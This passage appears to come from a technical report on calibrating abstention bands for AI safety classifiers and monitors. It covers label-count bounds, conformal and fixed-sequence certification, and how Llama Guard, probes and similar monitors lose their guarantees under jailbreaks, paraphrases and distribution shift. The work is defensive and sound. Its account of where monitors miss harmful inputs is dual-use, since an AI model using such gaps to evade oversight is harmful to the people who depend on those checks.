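*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* measured how much a few examples can improve a detector. The researchers trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic texts, then for 20 more passes on an equal mix of high-stakes and low-stakes examples from the same sources as four of their test datasets. Just 32 of these examples raised the probes' average area under the ROC curve, and with more examples it exceeded that of the best prompted language model, Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on the small sample alone did much worse, and the synthetic training still helped with 256 examples.

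This gain is in ranking, and it doesn't show where a band's edges belong. The test data were also unusually clear-cut. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded texts rated 4 to 7 and texts rated with low confidence. Many of the discarded texts are probably the kind an abstention band is meant to catch.

A probe can rank inputs well and still perform poorly at a chosen threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.94 for a probe tested on high-stakes inputs. With a threshold calibrated to keep false positives below 5%, the probe caught only half of the high-stakes inputs.

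### What a clean test can show

Suppose a team has already fixed the lower edge and tests it on *n* harmful examples, and the classifier passes none of them. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A clean test on 10 harmful examples is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. The *Clopper-Pearson* bound extends the calculation to tests with some misses:

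| Misses in the test | 10 harmful examples | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 14% | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 51% | 28% | 12% | 6.2% |

The classifier in the invented example misses 8% of harmful inputs. It would have a 19% chance of missing none of 20 harmful examples, so a test of that size with no misses is weak evidence that the miss rate is low.

Solving for *n* gives the number of examples a team needs. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, the team must test 59 harmful examples and find no misses. A limit of 1% requires 299 examples, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. One miss raises the number for the 5% limit from 59 to 93, and two misses raise it to 124.

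If 1% of inputs are harmful, a team has to label about 5,900 random inputs to get 59 harmful ones. It can't rely on prompts that the classifier has already blocked, because those all scored high and a test on them would never reveal a miss. Prompts from a red team avoid this problem if they are collected without looking at the scores. The bound then applies to attacks like the red team's, which may differ from those in real traffic.

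Benign examples are much easier to get than harmful ones. About 60 random inputs contain 59 benign ones, enough to put an upper bound of 5% on the false-positive rate at the band's upper edge. That bound is too loose for most products, since nearly all users are benign and up to 5% of them could be blocked. A 1% bound takes only about 300 labelled random inputs, while the same bound on the miss rate would take about 30,000.

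The examples also have to be independent. If a team's 59 harmful examples are rewrites of six jailbreaks, the test may contain little more information than six examples would, and catching all six is consistent with a miss rate of up to 39%. Gao makes a similar point about AI agents that try a task several times. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each independent attempt, it has a 40% chance of raising at least one over ten attempts at a harmless task. A team should therefore measure the size of its calibration set by the number of tasks rather than attempts.

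One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless tasks for calibration. A 5% limit on false alarms requires 59 and a 10% limit requires 29, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao points out that the resulting false-alarm rate of zero was not a success.

The need for independent test labels also affects whether to adapt the detector. Suppose a team has 50 labels, half of them harmful. If it uses 32 for further training and tests on the remaining nine harmful and nine benign examples, a test with no misses would put an upper bound of 28% on the miss rate. If it instead tested on all 25 harmful examples and found no misses, the bound would be 11%. Further training could still be the better use of the labels, but the team would know much less about the retrained detector's miss rate.

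### Average and high-probability guarantees

These bounds assume that the team chose the edge before looking at the test examples. A team with only 20 harmful examples may instead use them to choose the edge, for example by putting it just below the lowest of the 20 scores.

A new harmful input from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of scoring lowest, and so being missed, is 1/21, or 4.8%. This looks good enough for a 5% limit, but it is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. The miss rate exceeds *m* if none of the 20 examples comes from the lowest-scoring share *m* of harmful inputs, which has probability

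$$P(\text{miss rate} > m) = (1-m)^{20}$$

For *m* = 0.05, 36% of calibration sets give a miss rate above 5%, and one in twenty gives a rate above 13.9%. The team has only one calibration set and can't tell whether it is one of the unlucky ones.

*Conformal* methods typically give the average kind of guarantee. One of them, conformal risk control, accepts an edge if

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

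where *R̂* is the share of the *n* harmful calibration examples that the classifier would pass, and ε is the limit. With 20 examples and no misses, the left side is 1/21, as above. A *high-probability* guarantee instead requires the miss rate to stay within the limit for all but a small share δ of calibration sets. It needs about three times as many examples at δ = 0.05, even when the classifier passes none of them:

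| Limit on the miss rate | Examples for an average guarantee | Examples for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared both kinds in practice. Their monitor checks a language model's output as the model writes it, using a safety score from a second model called a verifier. It raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold with conformal risk control in one version and with a 95%-style upper confidence bound in another. (They wrote the confidence level as 1 − δ, which the user chooses.)

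On mathematics problems, both versions kept false alarms within their guaranteed limits. The version with the average guarantee caught more of the wrong answers because it could use a less cautious threshold. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the high-probability version when a single violation would do serious harm and enough labels are available.

Both versions also controlled false alarms on two sets of harmful content, but the share of harmful outputs they caught depended on the verifier. They caught close to 100% on FineHarm, using a verifier trained for that dataset, and less than 80% on Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, using Llama Guard. Because the guarantee on false alarms held in both cases, a team could not have used it to detect a weak verifier.

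The same method can limit misses if the team calibrates the threshold on unsafe examples only. Schirmer and colleagues tested this on the mathematics problems. The miss rate stayed within the chosen limit, but low limits led to many false alarms.

With a band and a separate error limit for each class, a weak classifier would have a wide band instead of a high false-positive rate. For both limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, the team could allow a 2.5% chance of failure for each edge. A 5% error limit at each edge would then require at least 72 error-free examples of each class, instead of 59.

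### Searching for edges on the same data

Most teams want to compare several edges and use the one that leaves the fewest inputs in the band. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed a general method for this. For each candidate threshold λ, they test the hypothesis that its error rate *R*(λ) exceeds the limit α. If the data contradict the hypothesis strongly enough, the threshold is safe to use. The method guarantees that the chosen threshold λ̂ satisfies

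$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that each extra threshold tested is another chance for an unsafe one to pass by luck. If 20 thresholds were all unsafe and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Tests on the same examples are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

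The *Bonferroni correction* solves this by dividing δ among the candidates. With 20 thresholds, each must pass at 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which raises the number of error-free examples needed for a 5% limit from 59 to 117. If the team tries every pair of edges from 20 possible values, it has 190 candidates and needs 161 error-free examples.

*Fixed-sequence testing* often needs fewer labels. The team chooses the order before looking at the data, tests each threshold at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. For the lower edge, the natural order starts with the lowest candidate, because raising the edge can only increase the miss rate. The false-positive rate depends only on the upper edge, so the team can test that edge separately, working down from the highest candidate, without searching pairs of edges. Selective risk depends on both edges and can rise or fall as either one changes,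 so it has no equally obvious order.

The choice of bound matters as well. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe two ways to limit the error rate among the answers a system accepts. One is Clopper-Pearson. The other is Hoeffding's bound, which adds a margin to the observed error rate *R̂*:

$$\hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

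With no errors and δ = 0.05, this falls to 5% only at 600 accepted answers, ten times as many as Clopper-Pearson needs.

Their theorem covers a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with δ divided among them. But the algorithm printed in the paper tests every calibration score as a threshold, each at the full δ, so a team that copied it would not have the theorem's guarantee.

*Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a tutorial for the Python library MAPIE, searches for both edges of a band. Its simulated judge scores each answer by how likely it is to contain a hallucination. The tutorial requires at least 80% of "hallucinated" verdicts and 85% of "not hallucinated" verdicts to be right, with at most 20% abstentions, and sets the confidence level at 90%. Three pairs of edges passed, and 0.40 and 0.50 gave the fewest abstentions.

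Choosing thresholds that met the targets on the calibration data, without certifying them, gave 0.40 and 0.40, which leaves no band. On the test data, 80.6% of the resulting "hallucinated" verdicts were right, just above the target. The certified band reached 87.3% and abstained on 8.1% of answers. The uncertified choice was therefore acceptable this time, and the team would have had to review the abstentions to get the extra assurance.

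### Few labels fall inside the band

The band in the invented example contains 4.9% of the traffic. A random sample of 50 inputs would include two or three from the band on average, and 8% of such samples would include none. Only 32 of the 10,000 inputs are both harmful and in the band, so a team would have to label about 3,100 random inputs to find ten of them.

A team can get more information about the band by labelling only inputs from inside it. The classifier's error rate there, if it had to commit, is 35%. With 50 labels from the band, the estimate would usually be within about 13 percentage points of this figure. That may be enough to decide whether a second stage is worthwhile, because the classifier's error rate is high and the second stage's may be much lower. (The team would have to measure the second stage on the same inputs, against labels it trusts more than the reviewers' ordinary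 verdicts.)

These labels give no information about misses outside the band, and sampling the passed inputs doesn't help much. Only 8 of the 9,408 inputs the classifier passes are harmful, so a sample of 50 has a 96% chance of containing none of them. A sample with no harmful inputs puts an upper limit of 5.8% on the harmful share of passed inputs. That would be 547 harmful inputs, more than five times as many as the traffic contains.

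The team can estimate the abstention rate without labels. If it runs the classifier on 1,000 unlabelled inputs, it can estimate a rate of 4.9% to within about 1.3 percentage points. It should therefore use its labels to estimate the error rates.

### Fitting a probability map to 50 labels

Measured comparisons of probability maps fitted on so few labels are hard to find. In the closest result, Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on 100 examples, which improved Llama Guard's calibration but left it poor. It is easier to infer how each map behaves with few labels from how the map works.

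In a small sample, every harmful example may score higher than every benign one. Ordinary Platt scaling then has no best slope, because a steeper curve always fits the labels better. The map turns into a step from 0 to 1, and the band all but disappears. Platt's original method prevents this with *smoothed targets*. Instead of 1 and 0, it fits the curve to

$$t_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{N_h+1}{N_h+2}, \qquad t_{\text{benign}} = \frac{1}{N_b+2}$$

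where *N*ₕ and *N*ᵦ are the numbers of harmful and benign examples.

Suppose ten harmful examples all have a gap of 2 between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits, and ten benign ones all have a gap of −2. The targets are 11/12 and 1/12, and the fitted slope is 1.2. A band from probability 0.2 to 0.7 then covers gaps from −1.16 to 0.71. With 25 examples of each class and the same gaps, the slope rises to 1.63 and the band covers −0.85 to 0.52. The classifier hasn't changed, so the band is narrower only because there are more labels.

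Smoothing can also keep ordinary inputs from scoring below a band's lower edge. With 40 benign examples, the smoothed target for each is 1/42, or 0.024. If the fitted curve gives a typical benign input this probability, a classifier with a lower edge of 0.02 will abstain on it.

Even when the data suit Platt scaling perfectly, 50 labels leave a lot of uncertainty. Take the two normal distributions from the earlier example, with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and let half of the calibration set be harmful. The usual large-sample approximation gives these ranges for the fitted probability in 95% of calibration sets:

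| True probability | Fitted with 50 labels | Fitted with 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.57 to 0.92 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 to 0.16 | 0.010 to 0.040 |

The lower edge is harder to place because very few harmful examples score that low, so the curve there depends mostly on examples with higher scores. When misses are much worse than false positives, the cost rule puts the lower edge where the fit is poorest. If harmful inputs are rarer in the traffic than in the calibration set, the team also has to correct for prevalence, and the correction doesn't remove the uncertainty.

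Isotonic regression is riskier with few labels. If the 15 lowest-scoring examples are all benign, it gives them a probability of harm of exactly 0, and the classifier passes every input with a similar score. Yet 15 benign examples from a score range chosen in advance are compatible with a harmful share of up to 18%. Venn-Abers prediction shows some of this uncertainty by giving an interval, which runs from 0 to 1/16 (about 0.063) for a new input that scores below all 15. If the abstention band's lower edge is 0.02, the team would need 49 benign examples below the first harmful one to bring the top of the interval down to that edge.

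A *Bayesian prior* adds information from outside the sample. Suppose a similar product missed 2 of 100 harmful inputs, and the team treats this result as its own data. In the standard calculation, this data alone gives a 95% upper limit of 4.7% on the miss rate. If the team then tests 20 of its own harmful examples and the classifier misses none, the limit falls to 3.9%. With a prior that treats all miss rates as equally likely, the same test would give a limit of 13.3%. The 3.9% limit therefore comes mainly from the other product's data, and it depends on the assumption that the two products face similar attacks.

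With 20 to 50 labels, a calibration map with one or two parameters is usually the safer choice. A team with error targets can skip the map and set the band's edges from the order of the scores, but it needs as many examples as the bounds above require.

### When a certificate is rarely issued

A team may have too few labels for its procedure to approve any threshold. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) studies this situation in the task of deciding which of a language model's solutions to mathematics problems to accept without further checks. A certificate limits the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. Balaji says the procedure "fires" when it issues a certificate, which is a different sense from a classifier firing on a harmful input.

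The standard procedure in the study uses Clopper-Pearson bounds on a grid of 20 thresholds. To certify with 90% confidence that at most 10% of accepted solutions are wrong, it needs at least 51 accepted solutions if none are wrong, or about 195 if 5% are. The calibration sets contained 67 to 158 problems, so the procedure often issued no certificate.

This creates a problem for anyone who relies on the certificates that do appear. The procedure guarantees that at most a share δ of all calibration sets lead to a false certificate, and it counts sets that lead to no certificate as successes. Among the issued certificates, the guarantee is only

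$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{issued}) \le \frac{\delta}{P(\text{issued})}$$

If δ is 10% and the procedure issues a certificate only 10% of the time, every certificate could be false.

In one of Balaji's simulations, where the true error rates were known, the procedure issued a certificate for about 0.4% of calibration sets, and 69% of those certificates were false. If 1,000 teams each drew their own calibration set, about four would get a certificate and about three of those certificates would be false. That is about 0.3% of all the teams, far below the permitted 10%. In a typical false certificate, the true error rate was 4% to 12% above the limit in relative terms, so with a limit of 10%, it might be 11%.

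Balaji then tested real solutions from seven open models, scoring them in three ways, which gave 21 combinations. The error limit was three quarters of each model's ordinary error rate. In 15 combinations, the standard procedure issued a certificate for at most 10% of calibration sets. Balaji's alternative uses fixed-sequence testing, but starts at a threshold that accepts enough solutions for a certificate to be possible. It raised the average share of sets with a certificate from 10% to 28%, and the average share of solutions accepted from 5% to 16%.

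The value of more labels depended on how well the scores ranked the solutions. In a simulation with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76, the alternative procedure issued certificates for most calibration sets once they contained about 200 problems, and accepted half of the solutions with about 500 problems. With an area of 0.66, it accepted fewer than half even with 3,000 problems. A team with a weak classifier may therefore gain more from improving the classifier than from labelling more examples.

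Another method in the study, conformal selection, compares each new solution's score with the scores of the wrong solutions in the calibration set. Its precision depends on how many wrong solutions that set contains. With 25 and a 10% limit, it has to accept at least 38.5% of the new solutions or none. A more accurate model raises this minimum, because it produces fewer wrong solutions to compare with.

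A safety team that draws new calibration sets until one yields acceptable edges gives an unsafe band many chances to pass, as does a team that searches many thresholds without a correction. A team that redraws should report every attempt and estimate how often its procedure would have produced edges at all. Balaji made rough estimates of this kind by simulation before using any calibration labels. They were off by 10 percentage points on average but ranked the 21 combinations fairly well.

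### What 20 to 50 labels can and cannot show

A sample of this size can show:

- That an edge is badly wrong. If the classifier passes 30% of harmful inputs, a test on 20 harmful examples will reveal at least one miss 99.9% of the time.
- That the classifier does poorly inside the band. If it would have got 18 of 50 abstained inputs wrong, its true error rate there is probably between 23% and 50%.
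- That the policy has gaps. Even two or three examples that the labellers can't agree on may be enough to identify a missing rule.
- That a false-positive rate is not extreme. With no false positives among 50 benign examples, the upper bound is 5.8%.

It cannot show:

- That the miss rate is below 5%, even if all 50 examples are harmful and the classifier passes none of them.
- That a lower edge of 0.02 is in the right place. An input at this true probability could easily have a fitted probability of 0.002 or 0.16.
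- Which of two similar classifiers misses less. If their miss rates are 4% and 8% and each faces its own 50 harmful examples, the worse one will do at least as well in about a quarter of such tests.
- That the band works for every type of attack. If 50 harmful examples cover ten types equally, a clean result on the five examples of one type allows a miss rate of up to 45% for that type.
- That the error rates will hold on traffic that differs from the calibration examples.

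## Does a band keep its error rates after deployment?

Suppose a team shows in March, with 95% confidence, that its classifier passes at most 5% of harmful inputs. By June, the product may have users in another country, a revised policy and a new underlying model. The March result applies only to inputs like those in the calibration set, so in June the classifier could pass well over 5% of harmful inputs.

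### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees assume that calibration and deployment inputs are *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. With *Z*ᵢ for an input and its label, the condition is

$$P(Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}) = P(Z_{\pi(1)}, \dots, Z_{\pi(n+1)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \pi$$

The 1/21 chance that a new harmful input scores below all 20 calibration examples depends on this condition. If harmful inputs now tend to score lower than they did in March, the chance is higher than 1/21, but the calibration set can't show by how much.

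*ConformalGuard* (2026), which covers filters for phishing and spam email, gives a limit on the damage. If an edge keeps false positives to a rate α on the calibration distribution, then after a shift

$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \alpha + \varepsilon$$

where ε is the *total variation distance* between the old and new benign inputs, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of inputs. With α at 1% and ε at 5%, the rate could rise to 6%. The same argument works for misses at the lower edge, using the distance between old and new harmful inputs.

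A team can find a lower limit on ε, but can't easily find an upper one. It can train a model to tell old inputs from new ones. If the model errs on 40% of an even mix, ε is at least 1 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.20, but it may be larger because a better model might make fewer errors. A large ε doesn't always do harm. *VX-One* (Santillana, 2026), a study of classifiers for network attacks and malware, measured a distance of at least 0.15 to 0.24 on one set of malware files. The conformal sets still contained the right label for 89.5% to 93.5% of files in each of twelve weeks.

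Exchangeability has to hold separately for each class. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses safe calibration examples to derive a limit on false positives, and notes that this does not limit false negatives. An upper edge set on benign inputs can therefore keep its false-positive rate while a new kind of attack scores below the lower edge and is passed.

Abstaining on more inputs can raise selective risk, as shown earlier. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) describes how a shift can cause this in a rule that uses two thresholds to control how long a model reasons. If the lower threshold starts to remove proportionally more right answers than wrong ones, the upper threshold's guarantee fails, even though the upper threshold hasn't changed.

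### Which edge fails?

| Change | Edge most at risk | Does the abstention rate reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| More benign inputs on borderline topics | Upper | Usually, because more inputs fall in the band |
| A language the classifier reads poorly | Lower | Only if the scores move into or out of the band |
| Inputs longer than the classifier can read | Lower | Usually not |
| A new kind of harm | Lower | Not if it scores near 0 |
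| A policy that counts more content as harmful | Lower | No |
| A policy that counts less content as harmful | Upper | No |
| A new underlying model, for a probe | Both | Unreliably |

If a chat product becomes popular with network engineers, more benign users will ask about security holes. Some of their questions will score above the band's upper edge and become false positives. Many more will fall inside the band and go to review, so the review queue will probably grow before anyone counts the false positives.

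Long inputs can cause errors that don't show in the scores. Leong (2026) encountered this problem in an experiment reported in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. The test code cut every text to 1,000 characters, so the classifiers received only the harmless part of 200 of the 300 examples. A deployed system with a similar limit would confidently pass such inputs.

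A revised policy changes the labels but not the scores. In the invented example with 10,000 inputs, the classifier passes 8 of 100 harmful inputs and abstains on 492 inputs in total. If a new rule classes 20 of the other passed inputs as harmful, the classifier still abstains on 492 inputs, but it now misses 28 of 120 harmful ones, and its miss rate rises from 8% to 23%.

Updating the chat model affects probes most, because they read that model's activations. A separate guard model reads only text, but the replies it classifies will change too. Liu and colleagues found that a guard's calibration varied with the model that wrote the replies.

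In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated a model update by adding noise to a toxicity classifier's input embeddings, which are vectors that represent text, much like a probe's input. The classifier's area under the ROC curve fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, which is chance level, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Of its errors, 72% had a confidence above 0.8, so an abstention band from 0.2 to 0.8 would have covered only 28% of them.

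Real updates may do less damage than the noise in this test. Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as a rotation of about 1°, but their formula as written adds random noise with σ = 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions. That noise has a length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself, and would rotate the embedding by about 31°. The test may therefore be much harsher than their description suggests.

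People can also deliberately look for inputs that score outside the band, so error rates from ordinary traffic don't bound the errors against them.

### Confident errors on unseen attacks

Santillana trained small neural networks to label network traffic as normal or as one of several kinds of attack. The networks abstained when the most likely label had a probability below 0.5. To simulate a new threat, Santillana removed one family of attacks from the training data and tested the networks on that family.

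On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, abstention rates on unseen attack families ranged from 3% to 92%. On CIC-IDS2017, the rate was 0% for six of the seven families and 0.05% for the other. The CIC-IDS2017 network labelled most of the unseen attacks as normal traffic. For five of the seven families, the median probability it gave its chosen label was at least 0.999.

This network was almost perfectly calibrated on familiar traffic, with an expected calibration error of 0.1% or less. So good calibration before deployment doesn't indicate that a band will catch unfamiliar inputs.

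A stricter threshold helped on only one of the datasets:

| Threshold | Average abstention on unseen families, UNSW-NB15 | Average abstention on unseen families, CIC-IDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5% | about 0% |
| 0.99 | 97.3% | 17.8% |

### Certified thresholds on new data

In *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models that draw a box around an object described in words. Their detector scores how likely the box is to be wrong, and the system keeps only answers that score below a threshold. They chose the threshold by fixed-sequence testing, which should keep the error rate within the target for at least 90% of calibration sets.

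The guarantee held when calibration and test items came from the same source. In one test with a 10% error target, the error rate exceeded the target in 2.1% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When a threshold calibrated on one dataset, RefCOCO, was applied to another, Objects365, with an 8% target, the error rate exceeded the target in 68% and 78% of splits for two models and in 2% for a third. A team with only RefCOCO labels would have had a certificate for each model but no way to tell which models would exceed the target on Objects365.

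Neither Santillana's study nor this one tests a language-model safety classifier. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) come somewhat closer in *SHIFT-JEV*, which tests language models that choose from a list of options, such as possible topics for a news story. They certified thresholds with a 10% error target and applied them to nine kinds of shifted data with three training runs each, or 27 tests per model.

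The choice of confidence score affected how often the error rate exceeded its target, even with the same certification procedure. When the smaller Qwen3-0.6B used its highest probability as the score, its error rate exceeded the target in 15 of the 27 tests. With a learned score that also included the number of options and the gap between the top two probabilities, it did so in 5. For the larger Qwen3-4B, the counts were 5 and 3, respectively.

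On two of the shifted datasets, even the smaller model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no useful threshold could have met the target. With a 5% target, some rules had no violations, but only because they abstained on everything or nearly everything.

Saeed and colleagues found a simple precaution that worked fairly well. They certified one threshold on ordinary data and another on two extra datasets that stood in for unknown shifts, then applied the stricter one to every input. With their full risk score, this left 3 violations for the smaller model and 2 for the larger one. The larger model answered 53% of the shifted inputs instead of 60%. They found this rule while analysing the results, so it still needs an independent test.

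### A test on safety classifiers

Leong's study does cover safety classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller models based on DeBERTa. Leong used conformal prediction sets built to contain the right label 90% of the time. The classifier abstains if the set contains both labels or neither. The table shows how often the set contained the right label before the shift, on prompts from public jailbreak collections, and on paraphrased harmful prompts:

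| Classifier | Before the shift | Jailbreak prompts | Paraphrased harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 83% | 40% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 54% | 18% |
| ShieldGemma | 92% | 69% | 19% |

These large drops don't measure how much a properly calibrated band would lose. All the calibration examples were benign and all the shifted inputs counted as harmful, so the guarantee never applied to the inputs in the last two columns. A set without the label "harmful" can mean that the classifier passed the input or, if the set is empty, that it abstained. Leong didn't measure abstention rates, so the number of actual misses is unknown. About 14% to 20% of a sample of the paraphrases were also refusals from the model that Leong asked to write them.

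The results show that a threshold set on benign examples can look sound even when we can infer very little from it about harmful ones. A direct test of a band would calibrate each edge on its own class, shift one class at a time, and count passes, abstentions and fires.

Leong also tried to repair the thresholds without new labels. The standard method gives more weight to old calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. Leong estimated this resemblance by training a model to separate old embeddings from new ones. For three of the four classifiers, the model separated them perfectly, so every old example got the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect. Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions first raised the share of prediction sets containing the right label by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma on the jailbreak prompts, but it may also have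 led to many more abstentions.

### Tracking scores and abstentions

A team can watch for changes without labels by comparing recent scores with a stored reference. Leong used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|$$

In 800 simulated streams, the inputs changed from benign prompts to shifted ones, most of them harmful. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every stream. In 87% of them, the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised no alarm in a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 inputs.

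Real changes usually affect only part of the traffic. In another simulation, shifted inputs had to make up 20% of the traffic before this monitor had an 80% chance of detecting them. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, had the same chance when they made up 4%, but it needed about 930 inputs. Harmless variety can also set off alarms. When Leong mixed benign prompts from five sources, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, so a team should set the alarm level using traffic as varied as its own.

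Tracking only the abstention rate misses changes that show up in the other outcomes. If prevalence doubles from 1% to 2% in the invented example, abstentions rise only from 492 to about 519, which could easily be chance. Fires rise from 100 to about 160, which is much harder to overlook.

Saeed and colleagues found a similar advantage in counting the model's decisions. Their test compared the proportions of predicted labels in a 50-item window with the usual ones. It detected 95% to 99% of changes in the class mix that monitors based on confidence or embeddings missed. But the changes in their data were large, with some news topics becoming 10 or 100 times as common as others. A safety classifier that fires on 1% of inputs would need a far longer window.

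### What labels from the band leave out

Reviewers label abstained inputs as part of their work, so a team may be tempted to use only those labels to check the classifier. Suppose that in the second month of the invented example, 30 inputs of a new harmful kind arrive and all of them score near 0:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs: pass, abstain, fire | 8, 32, 60 | 38, 32, 60 |
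| True miss rate | 8% | 29% |
| Abstained inputs | 492 | 492 |
| Harmful share of abstained inputs | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Misses among the labelled inputs | 0 | 0 |

The reviewers' labels look the same in both months. They cannot include a miss, because a miss is an input that the classifier passed.

The labels also overstate prevalence. If the team takes 6.5% as the harmful share of all traffic and corrects its probabilities to match, it multiplies the odds of harm by about 7. An input with a true probability of 0.003 then reaches the lower edge of 0.02, and the classifier sends many ordinary inputs to review. The labels are still useful for adjusting probabilities between the edges.

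To find errors outside the band, the team has to label a random sample of passes and fires too. If input *i* has a chance π*ᵢ* of selection, and *hᵢ* is 1 when the label is "harmful" and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of misses is

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{audited passes}} \frac{h_i}{\pi_i}$$

In month 2, the classifier passes 9,438 inputs. A random sample of 500 would contain two misses on average. Each sampled miss represents about 19 among all passed inputs, so two would give the correct total of 38. But the sample has a 13% chance of containing none. If the team labeled 2,000 passed inputs each month, it would expect about 8 misses in month 2 and fewer than 2 in month 1, which is usually enough to show a change.

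The team can sample more heavily just below the lower edge, where ordinary misses are more common. It should still give every passed input some chance of selection, because a new kind of harm may score near 0. Fires are much easier to audit. The example has only 100, so the team could label them all.

A team can run some checks without waiting for new traffic. After a policy revision, it can relabel its calibration set and compute both error rates again. Before a model update, it can run the same labelled inputs through the new version. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier with every update.

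### Refitting on recent labels

With recent labels, a team can refit the probability map or move the band's edges. This works best if the classifier still ranks new inputs in roughly the right order. In one of Santillana's tests, the networks trained on earlier days of traffic and classified later days, which included an attack family missing from the training data. Their expected calibration error rose from about 4% to 40%.

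Refitting the calibration map with labels that arrived a day late improved the Brier score on the hardest day only from 0.539 to 0.504, which is still worse than the 0.25 a classifier would score by always outputting 0.5. Retraining the network on the late labels improved its ranking much more, raising the area under the ROC curve from 0.56 to between 0.80 and 0.84, but its probabilities remained badly calibrated. A team in this position would need to retrain first and then set new band edges.

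Methods that estimate the new prevalence from unlabelled traffic assume that inputs within each class look the same as before, which is false when a new kind of attack appears. In Santillana's test, these methods estimated the share of attacks at 4% or less when it was 55.5%.

A refit can also make things worse, especially with few labels. Saeed and colleagues kept an update only if it did significantly better on held-out new data and lost no more than 5 percentage points of accuracy on older data. This rule helped avoid useless updates but was sometimes too cautious. With the larger model, their method was 0.4 to 1.4 points less accurate than simpler methods.

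As *ConformalGuard* notes, each recalibration creates a new procedure, so the old guarantee doesn't carry over. The team needs as many fresh labels to certify the new band edges as it needed for the first certificate. If it recertifies every month and each certificate has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong certificate in a year is 46%.

### A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs

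A team can also add a detector that measures distance from the training data, and abstain on distant inputs whatever their probability of harm.

The evidence for such detectors is mixed. Santillana tested one based on distance from normal traffic. On UNSW-NB15, its area under the ROC curve for unseen attack families was between 0.65 and 0.87. On CIC-IDS2017, where the band had failed and a second check was most needed, it was between 0.00 and 0.57. A value below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate attacks as closer to normal traffic than the normal traffic itself.

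Distance is also a poor guide to whether a decision is wrong. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, it ranked errors about as well as chance, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.54 and 0.50 for the two models. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some familiar-looking questions. Adding distance to the risk score raised the number of violations across three error targets from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one.

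Training the classifier with an "unknown" class can work better if enough examples exist. Santillana did this with 2.19 million "unknown" files, made up of harmless files and malware from rare families. When one known family later changed, the model put 85% of that family's files in the unknown class instead of assigning them to the wrong family. A safety team without a comparable set of examples could still use a distance detector to choose extra inputs for the audit, where a false alarm wastes one label but doesn't delay a user.
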